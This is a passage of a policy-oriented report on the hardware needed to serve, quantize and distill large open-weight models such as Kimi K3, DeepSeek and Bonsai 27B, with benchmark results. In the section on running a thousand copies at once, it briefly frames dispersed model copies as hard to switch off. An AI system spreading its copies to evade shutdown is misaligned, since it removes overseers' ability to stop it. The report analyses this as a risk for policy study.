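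K3 can run on fewer than 64 accelerators. On the day Moonshot released the weights, AMD (2026) published a set-up with eight MI355X accelerators, but noted that it was not aiming for peak performance. Nvidia's deployment guide for K3 includes a set-up with 16 GB300s, half for prefill and half for decode, and a larger one with 48 GB200s.

The minimum hardware an operator reports can fall quickly. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the "minimum deployment unit" for decode at 320 accelerators, each with a single expert. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek was using 144 for the same model. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of the company's own chips in a supernode, and Huawei typically uses 160 of them for decode and 16 for prefill, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). A government that treated these sizes as the least hardware needed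 to run the model would set its threshold far too high.

V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has the same gap. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide for Huawei hardware, specifies 16 chips with 128 GB each or 32 chips with 64 GB each, which is 2 TB of memory either way. Nvidia mentions recipes for the model that scale to more than 100 GPUs.

A much smaller system can also serve many people if each server holds a whole copy of the model. *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on three prefill and four decode servers with H200s. The target was 5 million tokens a minute, at 50 tokens a second for each user. With three decode servers, the system maintained that speed for each user up to about 3.6 million tokens a minute, and the prefill servers had spare capacity.

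Independent benchmarks confirm that rack-scale links raise throughput, especially when users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis tests many systems with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and seems to count both in its totals. At 37 tokens a second per user, a GB200 NVL72 running R1 processed 7,073 tokens a second per chip and AMD's MI325X processed 636, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1*. At 49 tokens a second, the figures were 6,529 and 336, so Nvidia's lead grew from 11 times to 19. Nvidia's chip is also newer, so the links probably explain only part of the lead.

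Older chips can perform very badly when each user needs fast output. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an H100 produced only 74 tokens a second when each user received 50 a second, although it reached 1,376 in its best configuration. The seven-server test above produced about 1,440 per H200 at the same speed per user, if each server had the usual eight chips. Much of the difference is probably because R1 fits in a server with eight H200s but is slightly too large for one with eight H100s, so the H100s have to communicate over the slower network between servers.

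Software also affects these results. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. Any estimate of how many accelerators a model needs can therefore be out of date within weeks of the model's release.

### A thousand copies at once

On shared hardware, one set of weights can be used for a thousand separate tasks at once, just as it is used to serve a thousand users. People who worry about AI systems acting on their own often imagine a thousand copies of a model working at the same time, and those copies could all share one set of weights.

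At DeepSeek's average of 51 answers per accelerator, running 1,000 tasks at once takes about 20 H800s, including those for prefill, which is fewer than three servers. The 20 H800s have 1,600 GB of memory, which would be enough for the 671 GB of weights and the 350 GB taken by a thousand caches of 5,000 tokens each. The weights alone need nine H800s, so going from one copy to a thousand roughly doubles the hardware.

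But those 20 H800s are a share of a much larger system, and a stand-alone installation would be less efficient. DeepSeek's smallest units for prefill and decode together use 176 accelerators. Tasks with long histories also need more memory. If each of the thousand tasks had a 128,000-token history, the caches would take 9 TB, and the total would rise to more than 120 H800s.

Speed matters even more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* gives results for V4 Pro on a GB300 NVL72, a newer 72-chip rack, at three speeds. Assuming that one token in nine is output, they imply the following:

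| Speed of each task | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Tasks per chip | Chips for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 tokens/s | 9,507 | 15 | 67 |
| 129 tokens/s | 3,507 | 3 | 330 |
| 187 tokens/s | 502 | 0.3 | 3,350 |

One rack can do the work at 71 tokens a second. Making each task 2.6 times faster takes 50 times as many chips, because at high speeds the chips can serve only a few users each time they read the model's weights.

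At the other extreme, Zhao and colleagues mention that a single private copy of V3 can run on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, at nearly 20 tokens a second. Its owner gets text about as fast as DeepSeek's customers did. A thousand of these servers would cost $10 million to buy, while 20 H800s would cost about $350,000 a year to rent at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Someone with the money could still prefer the thousand servers, because they could be kept in a thousand places and nobody could switch them all off at once.

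There are options in between, especially for smaller models. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash on one server with four of AMD's older MI250 accelerators. The server generated 89 tokens a second for one user and a total of 1,327 for 64 users, or about 21 each. Leaving aside the time to read prompts, 16 of these servers could handle about a thousand simultaneous tasks at the speed of DeepSeek's 2025 service, and they wouldn't have to be in the same building.

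A mass service generating a million answers at once would need nearly 20,000 H800s at DeepSeek's rate, about nine times as many as DeepSeek used at its peak in February 2025. A service of that size needs the central clusters that Kryś and colleagues have in mind, but a small company could run a thousand tasks on a few rented servers.

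## Experiments on storing weights in fewer bits

Developers have usually trained and released models with 16-bit weights, and people with less hardware have rounded them to 8 or 4 bits afterwards. Moonshot already releases most of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits, so anyone who wants a smaller copy has to use fewer than 4 bits.

### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store weights in this code, a program picks a scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.10, −0.32, 0.70 and 0.04 become 1, −3, 7 and 0. To use them, the chip multiplies the codes by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. The first and third weights are recovered exactly, −0.32 is off by 0.02, and 0.04 has become 0.

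The table rounds the same four weights to different numbers of bits, with a scale that always gives 0.70 the highest code.

| Bits per code | Scale | Stored codes | Restored weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 18, −58, 127, 7 | 0.099, −0.320, 0.700, 0.039 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1, −3, 7, 0 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0, −1, 3, 0 | 0, −0.233, 0.7, 0 | 0.057 |
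| 2 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.7, 0 | 0.115 |

At 2 bits, only the largest weight is left. A single very large weight can do similar damage at 4 bits. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the original four would become 0, 0, 1 and 0. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an extreme weight spoils only its neighbours. The scales take up some space:

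bits per weight = bits per code + bits per scale ÷ weights per block

For MXFP4, the format of K3's experts, this gives 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits. Larger blocks would use fewer bits per weight, but each extreme value would affect more weights. MXFP4 also spaces its values unevenly. Before scaling, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, so small weights get finer steps than large ones. With a scale of 0.125, the four weights become 0.125, −0.375, 0.75 and 0.0625. The smallest stays nonzero this time, though the others are less accurate.

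*Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) tested block scaling on tiny models that solve puzzles by refining an answer step by step. At 4 bits with one scale for a whole grid of numbers, accuracy on Sudoku never improved from one step to the next. With MXFP4, the models matched or approached full-precision accuracy. The paper notes that researchers widely report losses from 4-bit formats of this kind in language models, and suggests that tiny models do better because their weights have a narrow range.

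### Correcting for the errors

Simple rounding treats each weight separately and ignores the combined effect on the layer's output, which adds up many weights multiplied by their inputs. GPTQ, a method that Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible.

Suppose two weights are both 0.14 and always receive the same input. Rounding each to the nearest 0.1 turns both into 0.1, so their sum falls from 0.28 to 0.2. GPTQ would round the first to 0.1, add the missing 0.04 to the second, and round the resulting 0.18 to 0.2. The sum is then 0.3, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. AWQ, a 2023 method, uses sample text to find the weights that affect the output most, and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less. Neither method requires retraining.

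In quantization-aware training, the training program rounds the weights each time it runs the model, so the adjustments favour weights that still work after rounding. The choice of training text matters a lot. *Right On Q* (2026) trained models on text the models had generated. With 2-bit weights, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B then solved 46.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 28.3% after an earlier quantization-aware method.

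Some developers go further and keep only the sign of each weight. The four weights above, with their average size of 0.29 as the scale, would become 0.29, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.29. This loses most of the information in the original weights, so a model has to be trained to work with this format. Another format allows three values, −1, 0 and 1. Each weight then takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in theory, but some software stores it in 2 bits.

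### Results from 8 bits down to 2

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest comparisons, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The models kept their accuracy when both the weights and the intermediate results used 8 bits. With 4-bit weights, accuracy stayed close to the original, and the smallest model lost 1.36 points on average.

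Storing weights in three bits lowered scores far more. That model's average fell from 48.7 to 38.1 with GPTQ and to 32.1 with AWQ. Scores fell most on the hardest questions. Between AWQ's 4-bit and 3-bit versions, scores fell from 83.5 to 65.8 on primary-school arithmetic and from 23.3 to 3.3 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

The number of bits doesn't determine the loss by itself. *PRISM* (2026) measured how much the average error of one model, its "risk", changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

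| Version | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 0.004 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 0.008 |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 0.012 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 0.173 |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 0.285 |
| Q3_K_M (3 bits) | 0.165 |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 0.498 |

The worst 4-bit version changed the risk 38 times as much as the best one, and more than the 3-bit version did, so saying that a model "works at 4 bits" means little without the name of the method.

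Larger models tolerate rounding better. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests at 4 bits, while Qwen3-4B lost a lot on the 2025 AIME. Both got worse at 3 bits.

At 2 bits, models' reasoning starts to fail. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the models' full reasoning and found two main problems: a model may never find a route to the answer ("path-finding failure") or may fail to settle on one ("commitment failure"). *Right On Q* describes models that keep repeating the same sentence or calculation. The models it examined never did this on 500 mathematics problems at full precision, but did so much more often after quantization. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own output reduced such errors to 2.4% of the questions at 2 bits.

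How much of this applies to K3 is unclear, because K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest model tested here. If size keeps helping, K3 might perform better at 3 or 2 bits than these results suggest. Testing this is expensive, and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* left out even 70-billion-parameter models because of the cost.

### Losses that an average can hide

General tests are a poor guide to how well a compressed model reasons. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, settings that noticeably cut reasoning scores usually changed general scores little. According to the paper, a compressed model may also write longer answers, which would use up some of the time saved by reading fewer bytes. Liu and colleagues found that answers did not get longer in models that had lost little accuracy, but did at very low precision, especially in small models. Going from 4.25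 to 3.25 bits cuts the data read per token by 24%. If the answers also grew by 31%, the user would wait as long as before.

Storing weights in fewer bits can also reduce accuracy on long texts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five quantization methods on five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At 8 bits, accuracy mostly held up at every length. At 4 bits, it tended to fall as the input grew, and the losses were significant when the input was in a language other than English. The size of the effect varied considerably between models and tasks, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

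The evidence on agents is harder to interpret. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search function or a program that runs code. A single wrong call could ruin the whole task, or the agent could notice the error and try again.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents at 16 and 4 bits on τ²-bench, in which the model uses tools while talking to a simulated user. It covered two model families, with and without mixture of experts, in two subject areas, with 456 simulations for each version. The final scores barely changed, but the 4-bit agents made more failed tool calls, such as calls to tools that didn't exist. They recovered from each error as reliably as the 16-bit agents did, and the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the extra mistakes rarely affected the outcome. In a real task, a failed call could do more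 harm, such as deleting a file or alerting the owner of a system that the agent was trying to break into.

Other studies also found changes behind a stable average:

- Dong and colleagues, whose work *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises, found that 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% in planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% in real-world applications.
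- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents on programming problems and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits. However, the model Devstral tried to use its tool much less often. The rate fell from 42% to 27% with AWQ and to 21% with GPTQ.
- *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish. A 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well from 8 bits down to 3, and the collapse came at 2. One extra attempt after a malformed step raised its success rate at 8 bits from 45% to 57%, so this mattered more than the number of bits.

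Even the scoring method can reverse a result. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested whether 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version when each was scored only on the tasks it could complete when nothing went wrong. There was no difference when the researchers scored both versions only on the tasks that both could complete under those conditions. The 8-bit version led by 28.3 points when they counted success over the whole process, but the 4-bit version led by 15 points when they also applied a stricter rule about answer format. The study used only twenty tasks and two small models, so it can't settle which precision is better, but it gives a reason to distrust any single number for how quantization affects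 agents.

### Do models trained on more data lose more?

Developers now train models on far more text per parameter than they used to. If this packs more information into each weight, rounding should do more harm, making newer models harder to compress.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) measured the damage from rounding the weights of models of several sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The damage grew with the ratio of training tokens to parameters. When the ratio was high enough and the number of bits low enough, further training made the rounded model worse, even though it still improved the original. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that larger or less fully trained models withstand rounding better, according to the summary in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024).

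The ratio of training tokens to parameters could help explain why small models degrade more when their weights are stored in fewer bits. Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens each, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the small model and 210 for the large one.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that data is the cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights, toward the end of training. In the open models that the paper examined, the damage from quantization rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, regardless of the amount of training data used by then. The paper argues that the effect attributed to data in the earlier experiments came mostly from their learning-rate settings.

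Which explanation is right affects how far models can spread. If data were the cause, a developer would have to choose between a stronger model and one that compresses well, but if the learning rate is the cause, the developer could train on as much data as before and adjust the learning-rate schedule. The later paper checked models at points during training, which makes it easier to separate the two explanations. Neither result puts a fixed limit on compression, because both concern rounding weights after training, and a developer can also train a model to work at low precision.

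### Bonsai 27B

The most ambitious recent attempt at very low precision is Bonsai 27B, which the American company PrismML released in July 2026. PrismML started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and produced a one-bit version and a three-value version. In both, each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale, which adds 0.125 bits per weight and brings the one-bit version to 1.125 bits per weight.

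PrismML (2026) reports that the smaller version of Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB at 16 bits, and generates 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 15 minutes. The three-value version needs 1.71 bits per weight in theory, or 5.9 GB in total. According to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, current software stores each weight in a 2-bit slot, so this version takes up 7.2 GB, which is too much for a phone app.

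The scores below come from PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*. The last column, calculated from those scores, compares the share of the test that the one-bit version failed with the share the original failed.

| Type of test | Original, 16 bits | Three values | One bit | Increase in failures, one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 times |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.6 times |
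| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.6 times |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.6 times |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.5 times |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 1.6 times |

The one-bit version lost almost four times as many points in tool use as in mathematics, and PrismML describes mathematics and coding as "nearly untouched". But the original model's mathematics score was already close to 100, and failures rose by a similar factor in mathematics and tool use. The mathematics tests may have been too easy to reveal the damage.

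*Bonsai 27B gguf*, by NoxNotreve, gives individual test results copied from PrismML's description of the model, and they show where tool use suffered. On BFCL, a function-calling test, the score fell from 77.1 to 70.7. On τ²-bench, which uses long conversations, it fell from 82.9 to 61.3, so failures more than doubled. A small loss of reliability at every step can cause a fall this large. In a task of 20 independent steps, lowering each step's success rate from 99.1% to 97.6% would be enough. PrismML says that long coding tasks, in which an agent edits many files and tests its own work, are not yet a strong point.

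PrismML compared Bonsai with builds of the same model that others had quantized by conventional means. A "4-bit" build, which actually averages 5.2 bits per weight, scored 84.99, almost the same as the original. A "2-bit" build, which actually averages 2.8 bits, scored 72.7, less than one-bit Bonsai, even though it is more than twice as large at 9.4 GB. The 2-bit build's score on the 2026 AIME fell from the original's 93.3 to 57.5, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 93.4 to 88.9, so someone who tried it with a few factual questions might not notice anything wrong.

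All of these scores come from the company promoting the idea, and there is little outside evidence. hipfire, a project that converted the Bonsai models to its own file format, measured how well they predict a sample of Wikipedia text. It used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. One-bit Bonsai scored 17.8 and three-value Bonsai 16.7, while a 4-bit version of the original model scored 7.4. One-bit Bonsai's predictions differed from the 4-bit version's about as much as those of hipfire's own 2-bit build, which is more than twice as large. The predictions of an 11 GB 3-bit build were much closer to the 4-bit version's.

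That result is compatible with PrismML's scores, though it looks much worse, because retraining can shift a model's predictions on Wikipedia text without ruining its ability to solve problems. The sample was only about 4,000 tokens, and hipfire didn't test any tasks. Its measurements are evidence that the model changed a great deal, but not evidence for or against the 91.7 in mathematics or the 66.0 in tool use.

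A few users described their trials in *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum. One found the one-bit version decent but extremely long-winded in its reasoning. One user also compared both Bonsai versions with Google's Gemma 4 12B at 4 bits and preferred Gemma for speed and quality. These are informal impressions. Gemma also takes at least 6 GB at that precision, so the fair comparison is with the three-value version, not the one-bit version. Still, someone with 7 GB of memory has to choose between a larger model at very low precision and a smaller one at 4 bits, and PrismML's table doesn't include small models.

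### What is left to save below 4 bits

The fourfold reduction in size that people often cite for quantization applies to models with 16-bit weights, not to those the developer has already compressed. DeepSeek-V3, which has 8-bit weights, shrinks by about half when converted to 4 bits. K3 would take 5,560 GB with all its weights at 16 bits, but Moonshot released it at 1,560 GB, which already achieves most of the fourfold saving.

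The next table compares formats for storing all 2.78 trillion of K3's weights. The last column gives the number of B300 accelerators, with 288 GB of memory each, needed just to hold the weights.

| Bits per weight | Size of K3 | Reduction from the released size | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,560 GB | none | 6 |
| 4.25 (MXFP4 throughout) | 1,477 GB | 1.1 times | 6 |
| 3.25 (3-bit codes, blocks of 32) | 1,129 GB | 1.4 times | 4 |
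| 2.8 (like the "2-bit" Qwen build) | 973 GB | 1.6 times | 4 |
| 1.71 (three values) | 594 GB | 2.6 times | 3 |
| 1.125 (one bit) | 391 GB | 4 times | 2 |

Another fourfold saving would require storing each weight in one bit. That would be close to the limit, because a format that stores every weight separately needs at least one bit for each, plus the scales. To go much smaller, developers would have to remove weights or build a smaller model.

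The first step below the released size would be to convert the weights outside K3's routed experts, which are probably at 16 bits, to MXFP4. This would save only about 5% of the memory, but it would raise the speed limit for a single user by the factor of two and a half calculated earlier. Moonshot presumably had a reason to leave these weights at higher precision, and converting them could reduce quality more than converting the experts.

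Storing weights in fewer than 4 bits is riskier. The experiments described here started from 16-bit models, while outsiders who want to shrink K3 have only the weights that Moonshot has already rounded. Ordinary rounding to about 3 bits has damaged reasoning in smaller models, so saving 30% of the memory this way may noticeably weaken K3's reasoning. Bonsai's results at even lower precision are more encouraging, but PrismML had to train the model on Google's data-center chips to get them. Doing the same for a model a hundred times larger would probably take a large cluster, but someone would only have to do it once, because anyone could then download the result.

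Even if the method worked equally well on K3, the one-bit model would take up 391 GB, far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop can hold, though some large workstations could. A model of about 740 billion parameters in MXFP4 would take up the same space, so one-bit K3 would be worth having only if it did better than the best model of that size.

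## Experiments on small models trained from large ones

Developers can also make a smaller model by distillation, which uses a large "teacher" model to train a small "student" model. The student has its own, smaller set of weights, so the limit of one bit per original weight doesn't apply. It can be as small as the developer likes, but it will be somewhat less capable than the teacher.

### Matching probabilities and copying answers

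Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training looks at only one of these numbers, the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. One form of distillation uses all of them. The training program compares the student's whole list with the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ p × ln q

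For each token, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and Σ adds up the results over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into a" and the vocabulary has only three words.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cup" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "mug" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "shoe" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
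| Loss in ordinary training, if the next word is "cup" | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Loss in distillation | | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Ordinary training gives the two students the same loss, because both gave "cup" a probability of 0.60. Distillation penalises student A for giving "shoe" a higher probability than "mug". A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a distillation loss of 0.75, the lowest possible.

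The other form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "cup" about 700 times, "mug" 250 times and "shoe" 50 times. The student's average loss over those completions would be the same as in the formula. The student can therefore learn the same information from written answers, but it needs many more examples.

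A developer needs the teacher's weights to match its probabilities, or a provider that supplies the full list of probabilities for every token. Training on written answers requires only the answers, which any customer of a closed model can buy. The company selling the model can forbid this in its terms and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it. Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher such as K3 can use either method.

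### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek gave an early demonstration of training on written answers in January 2025, when it released R1 alongside smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families that it had trained further on R1's output. Epoch AI lists scores for some of them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, with about a twentieth of R1's weights, scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own chat version of the same model scored 47. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, where the student scored 74 and Alibaba's version 70. OpenAI's o1, one of the best closed models at the time, scored 75 on GPQA Diamond and 84 on MMLU-Pro.

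Size still mattered, since the 14-billion-parameter student scored only 48 on GPQA Diamond. But in May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 family, and that model scored 61.

These comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from the teacher. Alibaba had trained its chat version for other purposes, and the 8-billion-parameter student started from a better model than the earlier students did. Researchers have to train the same small model with and without a teacher to isolate the effect of distillation.

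### How much a teacher helps

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did this with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text. For a model trained without a teacher, the loss follows a known pattern:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. More training text shrinks the D term but not the N term, so a model of a given size has a minimum loss that no amount of text can lower.

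For a student, Busbridge and colleagues found a similar formula:

L_student = L_teacher + m × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N and D now refer to the student, and the exponents have new values. The multiplier m rises as the teacher gets stronger relative to the student. A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Teachers of different sizes but the same loss produce equally good students.

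With a modest amount of training text, students did better than models trained without a teacher. With enough text, ordinary training did as well or better. Distillation therefore produces a good small model with less training, but it doesn't push the model below the minimum loss for its size. If a developer has to train the teacher as well, and wants only one student, it would do better to spend all its computing power training the small model directly.

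Many developers rely on more training text to improve small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. An improvement in small models is therefore not evidence that distillation caused it.

Distilling K3 is the favourable case, because the teacher already exists. Busbridge and colleagues count three passes through the student and one through the teacher for each training token, with each pass taking about two operations per active weight. For a student of 30 billion parameters, that comes to 180 billion operations per token for the student and 208 billion for K3. Training on a trillion tokens would take 3.9 × 10^23 operations, or 11 days on a thousand H100s running at about 40% of their rated speed. A medium-sized company could afford this, though not a hobbyist, but as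 with Bonsai, only one organisation would have to do it.

The largest model in the experiments had less than half as many parameters as that hypothetical student. Busbridge and colleagues measured text prediction, not success at tasks, and studied only students trained to match a teacher's probabilities. Their formula is therefore a poor guide to how well a student trained on R1's written reasoning will solve science problems.

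### Facts take up space

Small models lose factual knowledge in particular. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about 15 percentage points in accuracy. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points a month, which was not distinguishable from zero. If recall had improved as fast as reasoning, the rise would have been 1.29 points a month.

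By this measure, a model with a hundredth as many parameters as another would score about 30 percentage points lower on the questions, even if it were two years newer. The paper attributes this to developers having learned to fit language and reasoning skills, but not facts, into fewer weights. It compared models in general rather than students with their own teachers, so its evidence about distillation is indirect. The result is consistent with the minimum loss that Busbridge and colleagues found for each size, since a model can't predict a name or a date it hasn't stored.

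Missing facts are easier to replace than missing skills, because a small model with a search tool can look facts up, and an ordinary drive can hold a large library. This works less well when the useful fact isn't written down anywhere, or when the model has too little background knowledge to produce a useful search query.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta trained Muse Glimmer, the student, from Muse Spark, a teacher model whose weights Meta has. It released Glimmer on August 10, 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The trade publication Verdict describes three phases of training. In the first, Glimmer learned to match Spark's probabilities. The second added longer texts about multi-step tasks, with more detailed reasoning. The third combined worked examples and reinforcement learning with "on-policy" distillation, in which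 the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it token by token.

Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists 29.6 billion parameters, all active for every token. The smaller of the model's two 4-bit versions is 16.8 GB. Only 13 of the 52 layers keep a full record of the preceding text, so by the formula used earlier, a 131,072-token conversation needs less than 2 GB of cache. On an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming GPU, Meta measured 75 tokens a second, or 233 with speculative decoding. That is about two-thirds the speed at which vLLM's team ran K3 on eight B300s.

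The card doesn't give the two models' scores side by side, so it is unclear how much of Muse Spark's ability Glimmer retained. It describes Glimmer only as "generally less capable than Muse Spark", and Meta therefore exempts Glimmer from its rules for frontier models. Meta tested Glimmer for chemical and biological risks but inferred its ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker. This inference is generally reasonable for a student model, though a model that is weaker on average could still be stronger at a particular task.

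The card compares Glimmer with two other models of about its size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Glimmer came first in 12 of the 22 tests of ability, Qwen in eight and Gemma in two:

| Test | Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 1.6 |
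| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 21.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | 17.3 |

The three models scored almost the same on the difficult exam questions but very differently on practical work with tools. One would expect this if size limits how much knowledge a model can store and training determines which tasks it can do, but three models are too few to establish that.

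Meta also lists K3's scores on tests of biology and chemistry. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, K3 scored 89.1% and Glimmer 86.5%. The difference was much larger on MBCT, where K3 scored 58.9% and Glimmer 41.5%. But Gemma scored 50.6%, so about half of Glimmer's deficit on that test can't be due to its size.

For long tasks, the closest evidence comes from much larger open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, which take many more steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. If a model this large falls further behind on long tasks, one with 30 billion parameters probably does too, though how much further is a guess.

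### The lag of models that fit on one gaming GPU

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a GPU that cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch's data end that month, but later scores can roughly extend the comparison. Epoch AI has since published a score for a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5 at its medium setting. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* gives the leading models' score as 57.

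In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored only one point below GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 28 and 63 times its size, according to Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis had changed its index since April, so the 52 can't be compared with the earlier 42. But we can use GLM-5.2 to compare Qwen 3.8 27B with older models. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, from March, and was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Qwen 3.8 27B was therefore at about the level of GPT-5.4 and about ten points behind Fable 5.

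| Date | Small model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag | Distance to the best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months | 15 points (Artificial Analysis) |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 Flash, 35B | o3, April 2025 | 10 months | 12 points (ECI) |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | 8 months | 15 points (Artificial Analysis) |
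| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months | about 10 points (Artificial Analysis) |

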